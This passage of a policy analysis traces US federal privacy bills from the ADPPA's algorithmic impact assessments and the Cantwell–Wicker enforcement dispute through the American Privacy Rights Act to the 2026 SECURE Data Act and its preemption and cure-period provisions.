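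The company must also submit a yearly assessment if it is a large data holder. It easily meets the thresholds for revenue and number of users, but it qualifies only if it also holds sensitive data on more than 200,000 people, and log-in details alone don't count. If it stores the precise locations of a million users for a map search, it qualifies and must tell the FTC every year how the system works, what data it was trained on and what the company is doing about racial disparities. If it held little sensitive data, it would not have to submit a yearly assessment, even though its advertisements would be just as unfair.

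If the assessment revealed a problem, the FTC could bring a case under the ADPPA. It is less clear whether the agency could send the assessment to the housing department. Section 207(b) requires the FTC to share evidence of discrimination with other federal agencies, but section 207(c) restricts what it may do with information that comes only from company submissions. The people who never saw the better apartments would have no right under section 207 to read the assessment, and might not know they had anything to complain about.

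### Support and criticism

Access Now (2022), which had faulted Wicker's 2020 bill for lacking civil rights protections, welcomed the new draft, writing that the ADPPA "brings civil rights protections into the digital age". The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, was more guarded, and its letter two days before the House committee's July vote set out the bill's strengths and urged specific improvements. Mayer Brown noted that section 207 went further than most state privacy laws because it required companies to evaluate certain AI tools and send the results to a regulator.

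*ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, a post on the privacy blog The Nexus of Privacy, argued that the bill still required too little. It objected mainly to the loss of the outside auditors. It quoted the law professor Andrew Selbst, who argues that a system that relies on companies' good faith moves "from enforcement to encouragement". It also cited Facebook, which promised a fix after ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by race. Reporters tested the site again a year later and found the same problem. The federal government sued over housing discrimination in 2019, and Facebook settled in 2022.

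The Facebook case supports the demand for outside auditors, since journalists found the problem and then found that the company had not fixed it. Section 207 also supports the demand, because it lists what an assessment must contain but sets no standard for its quality. A company would break the law by skipping its assessment, but might not by submitting a bland one. An auditor whom the company picks and pays would be an imperfect check, though probably better than none.

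Under the ADPPA, only companies with at least $250 million in revenue had to do the yearly assessments, so The Nexus of Privacy dismissed the worry that outside audits would burden small firms. But small developers also had to do design evaluations. Section 207 names service providers in the design evaluation requirement and counts the largest as large data holders, which is hard to reconcile with the blog's complaint that the bill exempted government contractors and other service providers. Its objection that the bill did not protect whistleblowers was stronger, because employees are often the only people outside management who know how an algorithm behaves. Wicker's own 2020 bill had included a section on whistleblower protections.

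ITIF, by contrast, called the draft's focus on companies "that use algorithms" an "absurd distinction", because every organisation with a computer uses algorithms of some kind. This was a fair criticism of the June wording, but it is much weaker against the reported bill, which covers an algorithm only if it uses a complex technique and poses a consequential risk. ITIF also complained that the ADPPA's rules on data minimisation and privacy by design would raise costs and hold back innovation, but it did not direct that complaint at the algorithm assessments. The assessments would have cost money too, especially for a company with hundreds of models in use, although the bill let companies focus on the algorithms, or parts of them, that might reasonably contribute to harm.

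The House committee justified the duties by citing evidence that lenders' use of data had disadvantaged people of colour who applied for home loans. It also noted that some companies already assessed their algorithms voluntarily, while many large ones, including social media companies, kept using risky systems. If the committee was right, voluntary assessment had not been enough. But a legal duty to self-assess would have changed little at a reluctant company unless the FTC had the staff to read the submissions closely and bring cases.

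### Later bills

The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 privacy bill, took up the idea. Its first draft kept the ADPPA's trigger of a consequential risk of harm, according to the National Law Review, and a revised draft applied instead to algorithms that make a "consequential decision". The revision also brought back outside auditors as an option. The *American Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet*, which covers the draft of 21 May 2024, explains that a large data holder could either commission an independent audit or submit yearly internal assessments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department.

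Lawmakers have also proposed impact assessments outside privacy law. Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 relied on them and had wide support from privacy and civil liberties groups, according to The Nexus of Privacy. Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, both Democrats, introduced a new version in 2025. It would direct the FTC to make large companies assess the automated systems they use for critical decisions about housing, jobs, credit and other parts of people's lives.

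## Why did Maria Cantwell refuse to back the bill, and what followed?

California Democrats slowed the ADPPA in the House, but Maria Cantwell could stop it in the Senate by herself. She chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and decided which bills it marked up, as Lima and Schaffer explained in *Cantwell's elusive endorsement hinders data privacy talks*, so Wicker could only ask for a markup.

On 22 June 2022, the day before the House subcommittee voted, Cantwell told reporters that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had ruled out taking the bill straight to the Senate floor. His office was less blunt, saying he would support a bipartisan bill "that all four corners agree to", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022). The four corners were Pallone, McMorris Rodgers, Cantwell and Wicker, the chairs and senior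 Republicans of the two commerce committees. Under Schumer's condition any one of them could block the bill, and only Cantwell had not signed on. John Thune, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said it was "hard to see it going anywhere" without her, according to Communications Daily's *Cantwell* (2022).

### Cantwell's 2019 bill and her talks with Wicker

Cantwell introduced her own bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, with three other Democrats in November 2019. Like Wicker's draft of the same month, it let people see, correct, delete and move their data, but it went further on enforcement. Her office's summary, *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act of 2019* (2019), lists a "strong private right of action", protection for whistleblowers and penalties for senior executives. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Democrats Unveil Strong Online Privacy Rights*, she said the rights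 should be "clear as a bell", like the Miranda warnings that police read to suspects. EPIC graded the bill A-minus. Cantwell reintroduced it in November 2021.

Cantwell and Wicker had first tried to write a joint bill. Wicker had belonged to a bipartisan working group on privacy, but by July 2019 he had turned to separate talks with Cantwell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moran Tees Up Data Privacy Bill As Senate Effort Splinters*. At the end of that month he said in Bloomberg Law's *Senate Privacy Framework Would Give Consumers Power to Sue* (2019), "We're not going to have a private right of action."

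By December Wicker had softened a little. He told Bloomberg Law, in *Top Republican open to injunctive relief on privacy violations*, that he might accept a very narrow right to sue, such as for a court order to stop a practice, but he still opposed "a bunch of damage suits". He had hoped to publish a joint draft with Cantwell that left open private suits, preemption and a "duty of loyalty", meaning a ban on deceptive or harmful data practices. He thought they were close on the other consumer protections.

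Wicker and Cantwell also disagreed about the deadline. Wicker wanted a deal before California's privacy act took effect on 1 January 2020. Cantwell replied that the Republican majority and industry wanted that date so they could preempt California. The talks stalled, and in 2020 Wicker complained that Democrats were treating the private right of action "as a Holy Grail", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Bipartisan Privacy Talks Split With Second Senate GOP Bill*.

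In 2019 Wicker refused to offer Cantwell suits for damages, but in 2022 he accepted them in the ADPPA. So she had some reason to think Republicans would concede more if she held out.

### Cantwell's objections

In June 2022, Cantwell said the ADPPA had "major enforcement holes" and was too weak to justify overriding state law, because "you can't preempt states with a weak federal standard". She told reporters that she had negotiated many of its provisions with Wicker, but that the sponsors "took the enforcement out". She also thought its standards for children were weak. In an interview on 20 July for The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers, House Democrats back compromise to pass historic privacy bill*, she asked for limits on forced arbitration and a broad right for individuals to sue.

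California had reason to doubt that Congress would keep a federal privacy law up to date, and the same doubt made it reasonable for Cantwell to insist on strong enforcement before preemption took effect. The ADPPA would have preempted state laws when it took effect, but people could not have sued under it for another two years, which made the exchange more lopsided.

Bob Ferguson, then Washington's attorney general, supported Cantwell in a letter to the four negotiators. He objected to the 60-day notice period before a suit. He argued that attorneys general act for groups of people harmed by a violation, not for individuals, so the wait "will only delay the ability of individuals to seek relief." His office would have received those notices, so his opinion of their usefulness carries some weight. He also criticised the lack of whistleblower protections and an exception that he said could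 let companies keep data for internal research.

### The replies

Supporters of the ADPPA could point out that it allowed enforcement through the FTC, state attorneys general and, after the delay, private suits. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC agreed with Cantwell that the right to sue should be stronger, but said that "right now we have none." She thought Cantwell should schedule a markup and amend the bill if she wanted a better one. EPIC (2022) also asked for a markup in a letter to Cantwell and Wicker.

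A markup would have let Cantwell find out which amendments Republicans would accept, though she might not have won the changes she wanted. The Senate was tied at 50 seats a side and its committees had equal numbers from each party, so she would have needed Republican votes for her amendments.

Civil rights advocates, trial lawyers and other groups that usually demanded tougher enforcement now backed the House bill. Jon Leibowitz, the former FTC chairman, said they did so because they expected to have less bargaining power in 2023, when Ted Cruz of Texas was likely to replace Wicker as the committee's top Republican. Leibowitz also considered both the House bill and Cantwell's stronger than any state law, including California's.

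Cantwell advised colleagues, "Don't take the bait on a weak bill." She claimed that people pushing for a weak law had "infiltrated" even the civil rights groups. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record of EPIC, which had praised her own bill in 2019 and was open about the ADPPA's faults.

Cantwell's own support for lawsuits also had limits. Lima and Schaffer saw two versions of her revised bill from 2022, and the later one added a clause restricting class actions over "substantial harm". Class actions matter in privacy cases because one person's loss is often too small to justify a suit. The clause is well documented because the journalists had copies of the text, but they relied on unnamed people for the reaction to it. Those people said privacy and civil rights groups had strong reservations. An unnamed Cantwell aide called the clause a narrow carve-out. Her spokesperson, Tricia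 Enright, said on the record that the critics had not raised their concerns with Cantwell's staff.

### Wicker's protest in July 2022

On 27 July, a week after the House committee approved the ADPPA, Cantwell's committee met to mark up two bills about children online. Wicker objected in his opening remarks and asked the committee to take up the ADPPA, which he thought had the best chance of becoming law that year. "I regret this Committee's lack of progress on this very important issue," he said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Comments on Federal Data Privacy Efforts at Committee's Executive Session*.

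Wicker refused to support the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. He argued that a law protecting everyone had to come first and that the ADPPA already included several of the bill's provisions. He was more favorable to the Kids Online Safety Act but wanted changes, including wording to prevent conflicting state laws on platform design. The committee approved both bills. Cantwell still would not schedule the ADPPA until the House addressed her concerns about enforcement, as CyberScoop reported in *Children's privacy legislation advances through the Senate, but fight is brewing*.

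Later that year, Wicker blamed both House and Senate Democrats for the delay. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Urges the Advancement of Federal Data Privacy Legislation*, he said they had "the ability to advance this proposal" but kept disregarding the need for a national law. Democrats controlled the schedule in both chambers, but House Democrats had written the bill with him, and all but two of those who voted in committee had supported it.

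### How far the dispute was about enforcement

Cantwell's later conduct is the best evidence that enforcement mattered to her. Her 2019 bill overrode only state laws that directly conflicted with it. In April 2024 she and McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House committee, released the American Privacy Rights Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* promoted it as a way to eliminate the patchwork of state laws. The new draft borrowed heavily from the ADPPA, but the Congressional Research Service noted that it made the right to sue available immediately. Because Cantwell accepted broad preemption once she had a stronger private right of action, preemption alone cannot explain her refusal in 2022.

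Besides enforcement, abortion was also an issue. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* two days after Cantwell's June remarks, and in July she suggested that the ruling had changed the stakes, because "no one thought about the Supreme Court decision" when the talks began. Abortion-rights advocates wanted the bill to stop police from using people's data to prosecute abortions. Republicans were unlikely to agree to that, regardless of the bill's provisions on lawsuits.

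Four unnamed people told Lima and Schaffer that early in 2022 Cantwell had also declined to take up a bipartisan privacy bill by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, and three of them said that Wicker had supported it. An unnamed Cantwell aide said that one concern was the bill's weak protection against forced arbitration. Republican senator Jerry Moran gave some support on the record to the claim that she was slow to negotiate. He said that Blumenthal had sent her a few outstanding items from his own talks with Moran and that "nothing ever happened". Brookings' *Endgame on the narrowing path ahead for privacy legislation* also reported that she had stalled an earlier bipartisan bill.

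Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, went further and accused Cantwell of wanting to "blow up any deal". Leibowitz thought everyone in the talks was sincere. The public evidence fits his view better, since Cantwell's demands were specific and she later made a deal on similar terms. It does not show why she withheld a markup instead of using one to press those demands.

### The 2024 bill collapses

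Leibowitz's warning about 2023 proved sound. Both committee chairs backed the American Privacy Rights Act, but it lacked the Senate Republican support that Wicker had given the ADPPA. Cruz, who had taken over as the Commerce Committee's top Republican, objected to the private right of action and said the draft "has no chance of passing", as Communications Daily reported in *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move* (2024).

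Under the draft, some people would also have lost protections that the ADPPA would have left alone. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, lists Illinois's biometric privacy law and a health data law from Cantwell's own state among the laws the draft would have overridden.

The House committee cancelled its markup at the last minute in late June 2024. Roll Call's *Cantwell says she'll cut path for privacy bill despite opposition* (2024) reports that Cantwell insisted the bill was still alive and promised a Senate markup in July. The article lists preemption and the rules against discrimination among the main disputes. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

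Wicker became the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee in 2023 and its chairman in 2025, and he did not lead either of the main privacy proposals that followed the ADPPA. Preemption returned as an issue in 2025, when some Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a margin too lopsided to show much about any one senator's view of preemption. Republicans were seeking similar language again by November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Wicker's committee helps to write, but the final version did not include it. Wicker's support for one national privacy standard does not establish what he thinks about state AI laws, which cover many subjects besides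 personal data.

### The SECURE Data Act

In April 2026 John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in the House. It came out of a working group that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had set up in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*. Like Wicker's 2020 proposal, the bill would give consumers national rights but override state privacy laws and bar private suits. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it.

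Section 15 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) bars any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Unlike Wicker's clause, this wording ties the ban to the act's provisions, so it might save some state laws on subjects the act leaves out. But it has no list of exceptions, whereas Wicker expressly preserved laws on breach notices. The new bill regulates data security but does not require companies to tell customers about a breach, so courts would have to decide whether state breach laws survive.

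The bill has the same weakness as Wicker's minimisation rule: it ties data collection to purposes "disclosed to the consumer", and the company chooses those purposes. Its civil rights provisions are close to those in his 2020 text. It bars companies from processing data in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, but the FTC could not enforce that rule and would have to pass complaints to other agencies.

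The SECURE Data Act is weaker than Wicker's bill in other respects. It exempts non-profits, which his bill covered. His bill excused small businesses from some duties, but not from the consent rule for sensitive data. The SECURE Data Act would not apply to most companies with less than $25 million in revenue or with data on 200,000 people or fewer, unless they earned at least a quarter of their revenue from selling the data of 100,000 people or more. It might still preempt state rules for those small companies, because such rules could "relate to" its provisions, and their customers would then have neither federal nor state protection.

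Section 12(c) of the bill also requires the FTC or a state attorney general to send a company written notice and wait 45 days before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time and promises in writing not to repeat it, it avoids the suit, because the bill treats the violation as never having happened. A separate 180-day period in the bill applies to an industry code of conduct that is about to lose the Commerce Department's approval.

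Suppose an app sells its users' precise locations for two years without their consent. When the FTC's letter arrives, the owner stops the sales and sends the required promise. The bill does not define a cure, so the FTC could argue that nobody can cure a past sale. If a court disagreed, the owner would keep the money. Wicker's 2020 bill would have let a court order refunds in such a case.

### Prospects in late 2026

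At a House hearing in June 2026, the parties split over preemption as they had before. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, judged that the bill had deepened the divide on the main issues. Johnson (2026), in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, urged lawmakers to build on it anyway, because neither party can pass a privacy law without votes from the other. The need for Democratic votes is also the bill's main difficulty, because it offers Democrats neither the right to sue nor the FTC-enforced ban on discrimination that they had won in the ADPPA.

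The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small", with few working days left and no bipartisan bill gaining support. Meanwhile, states have kept passing privacy laws, with new ones taking effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Each one strengthens the business case for a single standard but also gives more members of Congress a home-state law to defend.
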